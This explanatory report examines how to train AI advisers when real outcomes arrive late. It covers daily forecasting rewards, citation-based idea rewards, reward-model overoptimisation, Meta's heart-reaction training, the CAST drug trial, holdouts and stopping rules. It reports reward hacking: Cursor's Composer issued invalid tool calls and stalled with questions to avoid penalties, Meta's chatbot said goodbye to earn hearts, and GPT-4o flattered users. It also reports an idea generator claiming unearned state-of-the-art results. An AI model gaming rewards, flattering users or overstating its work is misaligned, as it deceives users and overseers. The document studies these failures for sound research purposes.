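Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes the risk of leaked answers, but training must again wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the wait to about a day. At 20:00 each day, the system asked a model 500 questions that should have an answer by the next day, such as the highest temperature in a city. The model searched the web and made four separate forecasts for each question, and the system stored its searches, reasoning and forecasts. At 20:30 the next day, the system looked up the answers, added the rewards and updated the model.

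Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days. They then tested each day's versions on the same 500 new questions and found that accuracy, Brier score and calibration had generally improved. The eight rounds of feedback took eight days, whereas the debt service would need almost nine years to get as many.

On average, 36% of questions had no answer when the system checked, and it discarded them. That would leave around 2,600 usable questions over the eight days. Discarding unanswered questions saves time but may bias the training if events with late answers differ from the rest. It also makes the method unusable when outcomes take a long time to arrive, because a debt service that checked after one day would have to discard every case. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

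The models could also visit prediction markets during their searches. Market prices are often more accurate than a model's own forecasts, so some of the improvement may have come from finding and copying them. A service that wants accurate forecasts could accept that, but it would be wrong to conclude from the improvement that the models had become better at judging evidence.

A longer delay would also make the training data more off-policy, even if the system kept every question. With daily updates and a one-year delay, the model would change about 365 times between each forecast and its outcome, so it would be trained on forecasts from a much older version of itself.

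### Why an adviser can't use old outcomes in the same way

An election has the same result whatever a model predicts, so one outcome can score any number of forecasts. This is why GRPO works for forecasting even though each event happens only once. The model makes four forecasts of an event, and scoring them all against the actual result shows which was best.

Archived outcomes depend partly on the advice people received. Suppose the debt service's archive contains someone who received a strict repayment plan and fell into arrears. If a new adviser writes four different replies to this person, the archive doesn't show what would have happened after any of them. Giving all four the old result would provide no training signal, because GRPO scores each reply relative to the others in its group. Importance weighting helps only if the old adviser sometimes gave similar replies.

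The service could still train a forecaster on its archive to predict arrears from each person's situation and the plan they received, then use the forecaster as the simulator for training the adviser. But the forecaster may predict accurately for plans people received in the past and be wrong about what a different plan would cause, especially if human counsellors chose the plans and confounding distorts the comparison. Better Brier scores on old cases wouldn't reveal this error.

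Even a forecaster has this problem if people act on its forecasts. If a creditor refuses to freeze a borrower's interest because of a forecast that gives the borrower an 80% chance of arrears, the forecast may help cause the arrears. A trading simulation in which the trained Polymarket model made a profit of $52 on bets costing $433 also assumed that the model's bets didn't affect prices. The model bet on one share at a time, and larger bets would have moved the prices.

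### Rewarding research ideas by later citations

It can take years to see whether a research idea was valuable, and most ideas that a model proposes will never have an outcome because nobody carries them out. Two groups have tried to use the citation counts of past papers instead.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They trained a judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. On pairs published in 2025, after the training period, their most accurate judge was right 83% of the time, up from 72% before training. That judge and a smaller one also improved on pairs matched by author and institution, so they weren't relying only on famous names. (An answer counted as right only if the judge gave it with the papers in either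 order.)

So far this is ordinary forecasting, because the judge doesn't affect how many citations a paper gets. Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train a second model that proposes ideas. The model wrote several ideas in response to a recent paper, the judge compared them in pairs, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. By majority vote of three other language models, the trained model's ideas beat the original model's 81.5% of the time.

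This result is less impressive because a model rewarded by an untrained judge still won 73% of the time. Measured from an even 50%, about three quarters of the gain appeared without any training on citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas' real impact is unknown because nobody has tested them in experiments.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, sorted 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 into five classes by citations per year, from below about 0.3 to at least 40. A language model extracted each paper's research goal and idea without its results, and their reward model predicted the class from these. It was correct 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. But the training and test papers came from the same years, so the reward model could have learned which topics became popular,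 something nobody would have known when the earlier papers appeared.

They used the reward model to train an idea generator, and had three language models compare the impact of each new idea with that of the published idea for the same goal.

| Evaluator | Original model | After training on predicted citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3% | 20% |

All three evaluators preferred the trained model, but their approval rates for its ideas ranged from 20% to 82%, so the figures don't show how good the ideas were. Kale and colleagues note that the trained model wrote in more technical detail. It claimed that one of its ideas, a system for detecting faked faces, achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although it had only just come up with the system. The model may have learned to imitate the style of highly cited papers, which is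 much easier than coming up with ideas that deserve the citations.

The archive can't show whether training improved the model's ideas, because it contains only ideas that somebody carried out and published. Citations also depend on execution, timing and visibility, as well as on the idea itself. To test the ideas directly, researchers could carry out a random sample from the original and trained models, without knowing which model produced each one, and track how other scientists use the results over the next several years.

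## Testing whether the predictor survives being optimised

A surrogate index, critic or simulator can predict past outcomes accurately and still be a bad reward, because past data show only how its scores and outcomes were related when nobody was trying to raise the scores. Overoptimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the predicted outcome while the real one gets worse.

### Choosing the best of 1,000 answers

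The simplest way to optimise against a predictor is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the debt adviser writes 1,000 answers to the same borrower, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how much each answer would really help. If scores and real benefits both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the highest score will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. The expected benefit of that answer is

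0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 standard deviations

above the average. A perfect predictor would have found an answer 3.24 standard deviations better.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the score as the real value plus an independent error. Picking a high score then selects for both, in proportion to their variances:

real gain = gain in score × variance of real value ÷ (variance of real value + variance of error)

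A correlation of 0.5 means the error has three times the variance of the real value, so three quarters of any gain in score is error. An operator who took the raw score at face value would expect four times the true benefit. Fitting a surrogate index to past outcomes corrects for this, because it shrinks the predictions by the right amount.

When the predictor's errors are normally distributed, more selection still helps. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 answers gives a real gain of 0.77, and choosing from a million gives 2.43. The predictor overestimates the chosen answers, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

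### When a few errors are very large

That reassuring result depends on very large errors being very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if independent errors have much heavier tails than the real values, the real gain shrinks to zero as the operator demands ever higher scores. The highest-scoring answers are then nearly always no better than average, and score highly because of one huge error.

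Much the same would happen if one answer in 100 contained a phrase that inflated its score by 10 to 1,000 standard deviations, and these answers were otherwise average. If any of the n answers contained such a phrase, the most inflated one would be selected, and the expected real gain would be about zero.

| Number of answers | Chance that none is inflated | Real gain with normal errors only | Real gain with inflated answers |
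|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 1.62 | 0.00 |

If the operator had checked the predictor on 50 old answers, there would have been a 61% chance that none contained the phrase, in which case the predictor would have looked as good as before.

Developers usually try to limit such damage with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original one. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of

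probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the original policy

Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. For 1,000 answers, the divergence is 5.9 nats.

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the original adviser gives a certain answer one time in a million, and the predictor scores that answer 1,000 points too high. A new policy that gives it one time in 100, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points. Its divergence from the original adviser is only about 0.08 nats, and 99 borrowers in 100 get the same advice as before training.

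If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the real value, and there is no limit to how good an answer can be, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the real outcome. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but those they found were so improbable that using one in 1% of answers would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, they think the errors of real reward models probably aren't independent of quality, and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

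The debt service's predictor gives a probability between 0 and 1, which limits the size of any single error. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the extreme failure. But the service is looking for improvements of one or two percentage points, and the new loan raised the month-six estimate by 10 points while making arrears worse. An error that large can determine what the adviser learns.

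### How the real reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation by replacing human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the real reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the real reward rose and then fell.

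If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the real reward followed

best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where α describes the early improvement and β how quickly it wears off. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

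Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, since they only make the real gain smaller than the predicted one, so some of the errors must have been more harmful. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. In one test, using four times as much data improved results substantially, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. This is discouraging for the debt service, which can't get more outcomes.

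These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and later work has extended them to other methods and newer models. Some developers now train directly on people's preferences, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise, and that the curve for reinforcement learning fits them too. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

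Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the divergence, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The data can show the quality of only a limited number of answers, M, and the best of M normally distributed values rises only with the square root of log M. Once the divergence K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings little or no real gain and risks exploiting the predictor's errors. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

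Aouad and colleagues tested this by treating a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the real reward and training smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak reward. A rule based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

Doubling the debt service's number of outcomes from 100,000 to 200,000 would raise log M from 11.5 to 12.2. If the rule applied, the largest achievable gain would grow by about 3%, and the service could allow another 0.7 nats of divergence. Real outcomes are much noisier than the comparisons in the experiment, though the pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they haven't shown that the rule holds when training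 changes the model.

### Meta's training on heart reactions

The reward in these experiments came from another model, but Meta has tried training on a signal from real users, chosen partly for its link to a later outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted the company's chatbot to satisfy users in the long run, so they looked at which early signals correlated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. Users whose share of heart ("love") reactions was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of retention, and the same difference in thumbs-up reactions went with 5% higher odds. The comparison was observational, with some adjustment for activity on the first day, so people who were keener to begin with may account for part of the link.

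About one message in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which ones would, and tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained directly for hearts. The predicted scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions that Meta had measured in live tests, an excellent result by ordinary standards.

They then trained the chatbot on the predicted hearts, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions in a randomised test with at least a million prompts per version.

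| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and with the higher weight it sometimes did so repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

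The reward model correctly predicted that real users would leave more hearts, but these no longer meant the conversation was more useful. A developer who checked only whether hearts had increased would have called the training a success.

Han and colleagues report no effect on retention, but a test could hardly have detected one. The 28% rise was from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Even if the whole association with retention were causal, that would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. If half of new users normally stay, the sample-size rule implies that detecting such an increase would take more than a billion people per arm. The damage to conversations was visible long before a test could have shown any benefit to retention.

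The team limited the problem by trying several weights and choosing a moderate one. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Medicine has a more serious example. People who have frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress these beats seemed likely to save lives. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the trial, known as CAST, that tested whether they did.

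The investigators checked that a drug suppressed a patient's premature beats before randomly assigning the patient to the drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991). The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, a difference of about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated.

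This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the short-term measure but worsens the long-term outcome. The premature beats predicted deaths among untreated patients, but the drugs also affected survival in some way that the beat count didn't capture. Surrogacy failed in the same way in the loan example. Choosing a treatment for its effect on the predictor was enough to produce the paradox, without a search through thousands of options.

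*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, warns against applying the result too widely. The trial covered a narrow group of patients who had recently had a heart attack, and doctors extended its conclusions to other heart conditions without direct evidence. A predictor's failure in one population is no better evidence about another population than its success would be.

The paradox can also arise without a harmful side effect, if the treatment affects people differently. Bibaut and colleagues describe a streaming service that greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers but slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling, so average viewing rises while retention falls. In the debt service, suppose a new version raises on-time payment by 10 points among the 80% of people whose finances are secure, with no effect on their arrears. Among the other 20%, it lowers on-time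 payment by 5 points and raises arrears by 5 points. Overall, on-time payment rises by 7 points and arrears rise by 1 point.

### How often early and late effects disagree

Such reversals seem to be unusual in online products. Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of experts from 15 platforms, most of whom didn't regard reversals as a common problem and thought that published work overstates their frequency because a reversal makes a more interesting story. Microsoft, for example, reported that it found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

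The largest set of figures comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions made after 14 days with results after 63 days for 1,098 new versions of the company's recommendation algorithms. The predictions and the results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. None of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the predictions turned out to be significantly harmful.

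The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. When the index recommended a launch, the two-month result supported it in 79% of cases, and the index identified 65% of the versions worth launching. The long-term outcome was also an average over all 63 days, and the first 14 days make up 22% of it, so some of the agreement was automatic. Two months is also short compared with the year that the debt service has to wait.

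The index may still be good enough for Netflix. Running tests for two weeks instead of two months would allow up to four times as many experiments, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more would make up for the improvements the index misses.

The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list are more worrying for an adviser, because many of them concern quality. Facebook switched off some protections against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but higher than in the comparison group after three months. When Bing deliberately showed worse results, people made more effort to refine their searches at first, then gradually came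 back less often.

In all three cases, lower quality looked good or harmless in the early data. Training on early engagement would have favoured the lower quality, much as training on immediate ratings favoured the shopping assistant's false claims.

The lack of known reversals may also be partly due to companies stopping tests early. They usually do this when a test shows a very large effect in either direction. They are especially quick to end tests that look bad, so nobody learns whether the early harm would have turned into a benefit. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

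### Whether evidence from product changes applies to training

Most of the platforms' evidence concerns changes that people designed, usually because they had some reason to think users would like them. Training instead tests a vast number of small changes to a model's behaviour and keeps those that raise the score. Even if changes that raise the score but worsen the long-term outcome are rare among all possible changes, they may be common among the ones that training selects.

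Suppose 2% of possible changes to the debt adviser are tricks, which alter the predicted outcome without helping anyone. The predicted effects have a standard deviation of 1 point for genuine changes and 3 points for tricks, because changing a prediction is easier than changing somebody's finances. If both sets of effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the share of tricks among the selected changes depends on how selective the service is.

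| Changes the service keeps | Share that are tricks |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 2% |
| Predicted improvement above 2 points | 18% |
| Predicted improvement above 3 points | 71% |

A company that tested random changes would correctly conclude that its predictor was nearly always reliable, but the same predictor would mostly reward tricks if the company trained hard against it. These figures are invented, and neither the workshop nor the Netflix study measured how often effects reverse after direct training.

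The workshop participants agreed that an index can go out of date even for the kind of experiment it came from, and one of them gave the notification sent every seven days as an example of "metric gaming". A person chose that trick, but training on the index would push a model towards such tricks by default.

Meta's results are similar. The correlation of 0.95 came from versions of the chatbot that weren't trained on the predictor, and it didn't predict the goodbyes. But a light weight on the predictor did much less damage than a heavy one, and Spotify's recommender, which chose among existing podcasts by their predicted listening, improved results in a live test. The platforms' evidence therefore supports using a predictor to choose among a few versions that people designed for other reasons, but gives little support for training a language model against one for as long as the score keeps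 rising.

### Keeping a holdout and comparing effects

The only way to find out whether a predictor has survived optimisation is to measure the real outcome. Sigerson and colleagues' participants broadly agreed that validating a surrogate index requires some long-running experiments, but that even a few are very valuable.

The debt service should therefore keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for the full twelve months. If it holds out 10% of a year's volunteers, it can detect a difference in arrears of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for an equal split. If the new version is 2 points better, the holdout will leave another 200 people in arrears that year.

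The service should compare the predicted effect with the actual effect, rather than the predicted level of arrears with the actual level. If unemployment rises, arrears will be higher than predicted in both groups, but the predicted difference between them may still be right.

Comparing the predicted effect with the measured one can also reveal a failure sooner than looking for harm alone. The index predicted that the new loan would lower arrears by 3 points, but they rose by 1. Detecting a 1-point rise takes about 33,600 people per arm. Detecting the 4-point gap between prediction and result takes about 2,100 per arm, if the prediction has little statistical error. One month's volunteers, split equally between the arms, would be enough.

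The service could therefore start cautiously, giving the new version to half of one month's volunteers, about 4,150 people, and keeping everyone else on the old one until the results are in. If the new version recommended the loan, about 42 more people would fall into arrears, compared with 1,000 if everyone had used it for a year. The drawback is that most people would also get a good version a year later.

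An organisation with many past experiments can also check what would have happened if it had followed the predictor's recommendations. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 earlier tests to estimate the total improvement in its main outcome under several rules for deciding which changes to launch, and then adopted a new proxy that did better than the old one. This method measures the quality of decisions directly, but past tests of human-designed changes can't show how the proxy behaves under training.

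### Refitting the predictor and limiting the training

Once the outcomes arrive, the service should refit its predictor with data from the new policy and test it on people whose data it didn't use for fitting. It also has to record what the new policy does differently, such as who took a loan.

After twelve months the service has both the predicted and the real effect of each version, and can combine them. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives how much weight each should get in a decision. The proxy (here, the prediction) gets more weight the better its effects have matched real ones in past experiments, and less weight the larger the new experiment is. In the paper's simulation, effects on the proxy and the real outcome have a correlation of 0.8. If both are scaled so that a typical effect counts equally, the formula gives the proxy 99% of the weight with 1,000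 people per arm, 56% with 20,000 and 2% with a million.

The formula assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population as the past ones. That assumption is false for a version trained to raise the proxy, so the debt service should give the prediction less weight than Chou recommends, and no weight if the holdout has shown that the prediction fails.

The service also has to decide how far to train. It could limit the KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues found that penalising it had the same effect on the real reward as stopping earlier. They also warn that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

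The service gets too few rounds of feedback to search for the best amount of training one version at a time, but it could release several versions at once, as Meta did with its three weights. If a third of the volunteers used the old adviser, a third a lightly trained one and a third a heavily trained one, the service could detect differences of about 1 point between any two. If the heavily trained version had a better predicted score than the lightly trained one but led to more arrears, that would show that the best amount of training was less than the heavily trained version had received.

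### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before it sees any outcomes, the service should write down what result will end the run. After a year of rising predictions, staff will be tempted to blame a bad result on the economy or an unusual group of volunteers.

The service might set a rule to return everyone to the old version if arrears under the new one are more than 1 point higher than in the holdout. With 10% of a year's volunteers held out, this rule would reject an equally good version about 2% of the time and a version that was 2 points worse about 98% of the time. It would reject a version that was 1 point worse only half the time, so a service that considered that much harm unacceptable would need a larger holdout or a lower threshold. A second rule could stop further training against the predictor if the actual improvement is clearly less than half of the predicted one, even if nobody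 has been harmed.

If the service checks its results every month as more people reach the twelve-month mark, it needs stricter thresholds for the early checks. When the versions are equally good, twelve checks that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce at least one about 20% of the time. A false alarm about harm may be acceptable, since it only delays a new version, but repeated checks for a benefit would lead the service to adopt useless versions.

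The service can act on a failure before understanding it. The CAST investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because too many were dying, and when they published their full analysis they still didn't know how the drugs had caused the deaths.

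## Deciding how long to wait when products change every few weeks

A twelve-month check suits products that stay the same for years, which AI products rarely do. By the time the debt service learns how its first volunteers fared, the model that advised them may no longer be in use. The service has to weigh what a late outcome could still change against what it loses by waiting.

### How long models and experiments last

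OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and withdrew it from ChatGPT 174 days later, on 14 October, a date confirmed by Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). If someone asked it for debt advice on the first day, a twelve-month check would fall in April 2027, six months after the withdrawal. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, will be available for even less time, 167 days, because OpenAI plans to remove it on 23 December. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), the company generally retires models that are "two generations back" to free computing power for newer ones.

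Competition is much of the reason products change so often. Epoch's capabilities index combines many tests of AI systems. Between February 2024 and June 2026, models stayed at the top of the index for a median of about seven weeks.

Withdrawing a model can also change the adviser in the middle of an episode. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 in June 2026, existing conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model (Tech Dev Notes, *ChatGPT Web*, 2026). A borrower whose conversation ran from May to late October would have had advice from at least three models, and nobody could attribute the outcome to one of them.

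Models stay available longer to businesses that connect their own software to them through an API (a programming interface). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, but is keeping it in the API until 11 December 2026, about 16 months after release. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) also reports that OpenAI usually gives six months' notice, and that versions a customer has trained further stop working on the same day as the original. If the debt service had launched on GPT-5 as soon as the model came out, only volunteers who joined in the first four months would have reached their check before the shutdown. A retrained version, ready in month 13, would have been usable for about three months. The service could avoid this by running an open model on its own servers, where nobody else could retire it, but it would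 then fall behind the newest models.

Online experiments are short too. Sigerson and colleagues put the typical length at three days to three months, and cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so they can't spend a year on each one. On social media, the effect of a new ranking method on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test shows a little over a quarter of it and a three-month test shows 88%.

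A result that arrives after a model has been replaced can still be useful if it doesn't depend on how that model behaved. For example, if lenient repayment plans keep more people out of arrears than strict ones, that probably holds when the next model gives the advice. But a finding that one version's way of opening conversations put people off may be useless once a new model opens them differently.

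### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor sells software that helps programmers write code, and it trains its model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor records how users respond to the current version, turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then tests the new version to catch any serious decline, and releases it if the results are good. At that pace Cursor could complete about 1,750 rounds of feedback a year, while the debt service completes one every 13 months.

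Cursor uses real people because it can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer. In a live test, training of this kind made Composer's edits stay in the user's code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable the two smaller figures are. All three measures are also early. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and an edit that a programmer keeps may contain a fault that appears months later.

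Composer learned at least two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to issue a correctly formed instruction, called a tool call. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The debt service would create the same loophole if it left out everyone who stopped replying, since its adviser could improve its record by driving away the people most likely to end up in arrears.

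The other trick was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it got no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but asking one more never lowered the reward, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed because it was tracking that rate, and then changed the reward.

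Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and each complaint works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition is hard to meet, and it failed twice with Composer. Short rounds still help with repairs. If a reward had ten loopholes and each took one round to expose, Cursor could find them all in about two days, while the debt service would need almost eleven years.

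Cursor also wants short rounds so that the model learns from its own recent behaviour. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues say that off-policy data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. They expect feedback to slow down as Composer takes on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. Those users would judge finished work instead of a single edit, so each judgement should be more informative.

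### The flattering GPT-4o update

Quick feedback led OpenAI to make a well-known mistake in April 2025, when it released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The rollout took two days, at a time when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings were probably one cause among several. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's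 early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up would probably do well on them, so the good result added little independent evidence. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the checks required for release measured flattery, and OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts.

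The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The fault was visible in the replies, so OpenAI didn't need a twelve-month outcome to find it. The debt service should likewise ask experienced counsellors to read a sample of conversations before each release, and let their objections block the release. The counsellors would still miss faults that show only in late outcomes.

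*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It didn't say how long "long-term" was or how OpenAI would measure that satisfaction. Sycophancy has persisted, and in October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 for some users partly to make its language less flattering.

### When companies do wait

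Companies that depend on returning customers have a commercial reason to measure late effects, and some do. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have tested single features for three months or more. Airbnb's pricing experiments typically take four months. Facebook ran a test for over a year in which it sent some users only the most relevant notifications. Those users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the comparison group, so a short test would have got the direction of the effect wrong. When Pinterest tested notification badges for more than a year, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%, so a short test would have overstated the long-term gain.

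Google's work on search advertisements shows most clearly how a long experiment can change a business decision. Showing more advertisements earns more money today, but people who see many poor ones may learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they separated this slow learning from the immediate effect. Watching the experiment's two groups for longer didn't work, because the immediate effect was much larger than the learned one and shifted with the season and with other changes to the system. Even a small shift could hide the learned effect.

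They solved this by ending the experiment with a period in which both groups saw the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had seen before. But this gave no result until the treatment had finished, months later. So each day the researchers also showed the new advertisements to a fresh group of people who normally saw the old ones. The long-term group saw the same new advertisements but was used to them, so comparing the two groups showed the learning as it happened.

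The debt service could copy the design to find out whether a new adviser gradually loses people's trust. Each week it would move a few people from the old version to the new one and compare them with people who had used the new version from the start. Both groups would be talking to the same adviser that week, so if the long-term users followed its advice less often, their earlier conversations would probably be the reason.

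Hohnhold and colleagues usually ran each treatment for about three months. In ten experiments, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level along roughly exponential curves, all with the same rate of learning. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the changes to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, meaning the relevance of each ad and the quality of the page it linked to.

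Google then used the completed experiments to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measurements, so that later decisions didn't have to wait. Google had very few experiments to build it from, and several were similar to one another. The researchers warn that standard checks can overstate a model's accuracy in these conditions. They preferred simple, interpretable models, which worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the advertising system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

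In 2011 Google changed its advertising auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each advertisement. On mobile phones, where the learned effects were strong, it cut the number of advertisements by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, though their summary gives no revenue figures and they worked in the group responsible. Still, Google earned its money from advertisements, so it wouldn't have removed half of them without good reason. A three-month wait was short compared with the years over which Google could use the answer.

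### Rewarding now and correcting later

A service might hope to avoid the choice by rewarding the adviser at once with its best guess, then revising the reward as news arrives. Suppose the debt service gives a conversation a provisional reward of 0.75. The person pays on time in month one, so the service raises the reward to 0.80. At month six it raises it to 0.90, and at month twelve the person turns out to be in arrears, which makes the correct reward 0. The adviser receives the changes as they occur:

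0.75 + 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.90 = 0

The total always equals the real outcome, so the service can retrain every month and still use the twelve-month check. But as with potential-based shaping, the adviser may promote a harmful loan until the correction arrives.

The correction also changes a different model from the one that gave the advice. It makes the exact replies of a year-old adviser less likely, but the current adviser may recommend the same loan in other words, or may no longer recommend loans. Importance weighting can adjust for this only while the two versions remain similar. Suppose the service retrains weekly, and the mean squared weight between one version and the next is 1.02. If successive updates push the adviser in unrelated directions, 52 of them raise the figure to 1.02⁵², or about 2.8, and outcomes from 100,000 people are then about as informative as 36,000 outcomes from the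 current adviser.

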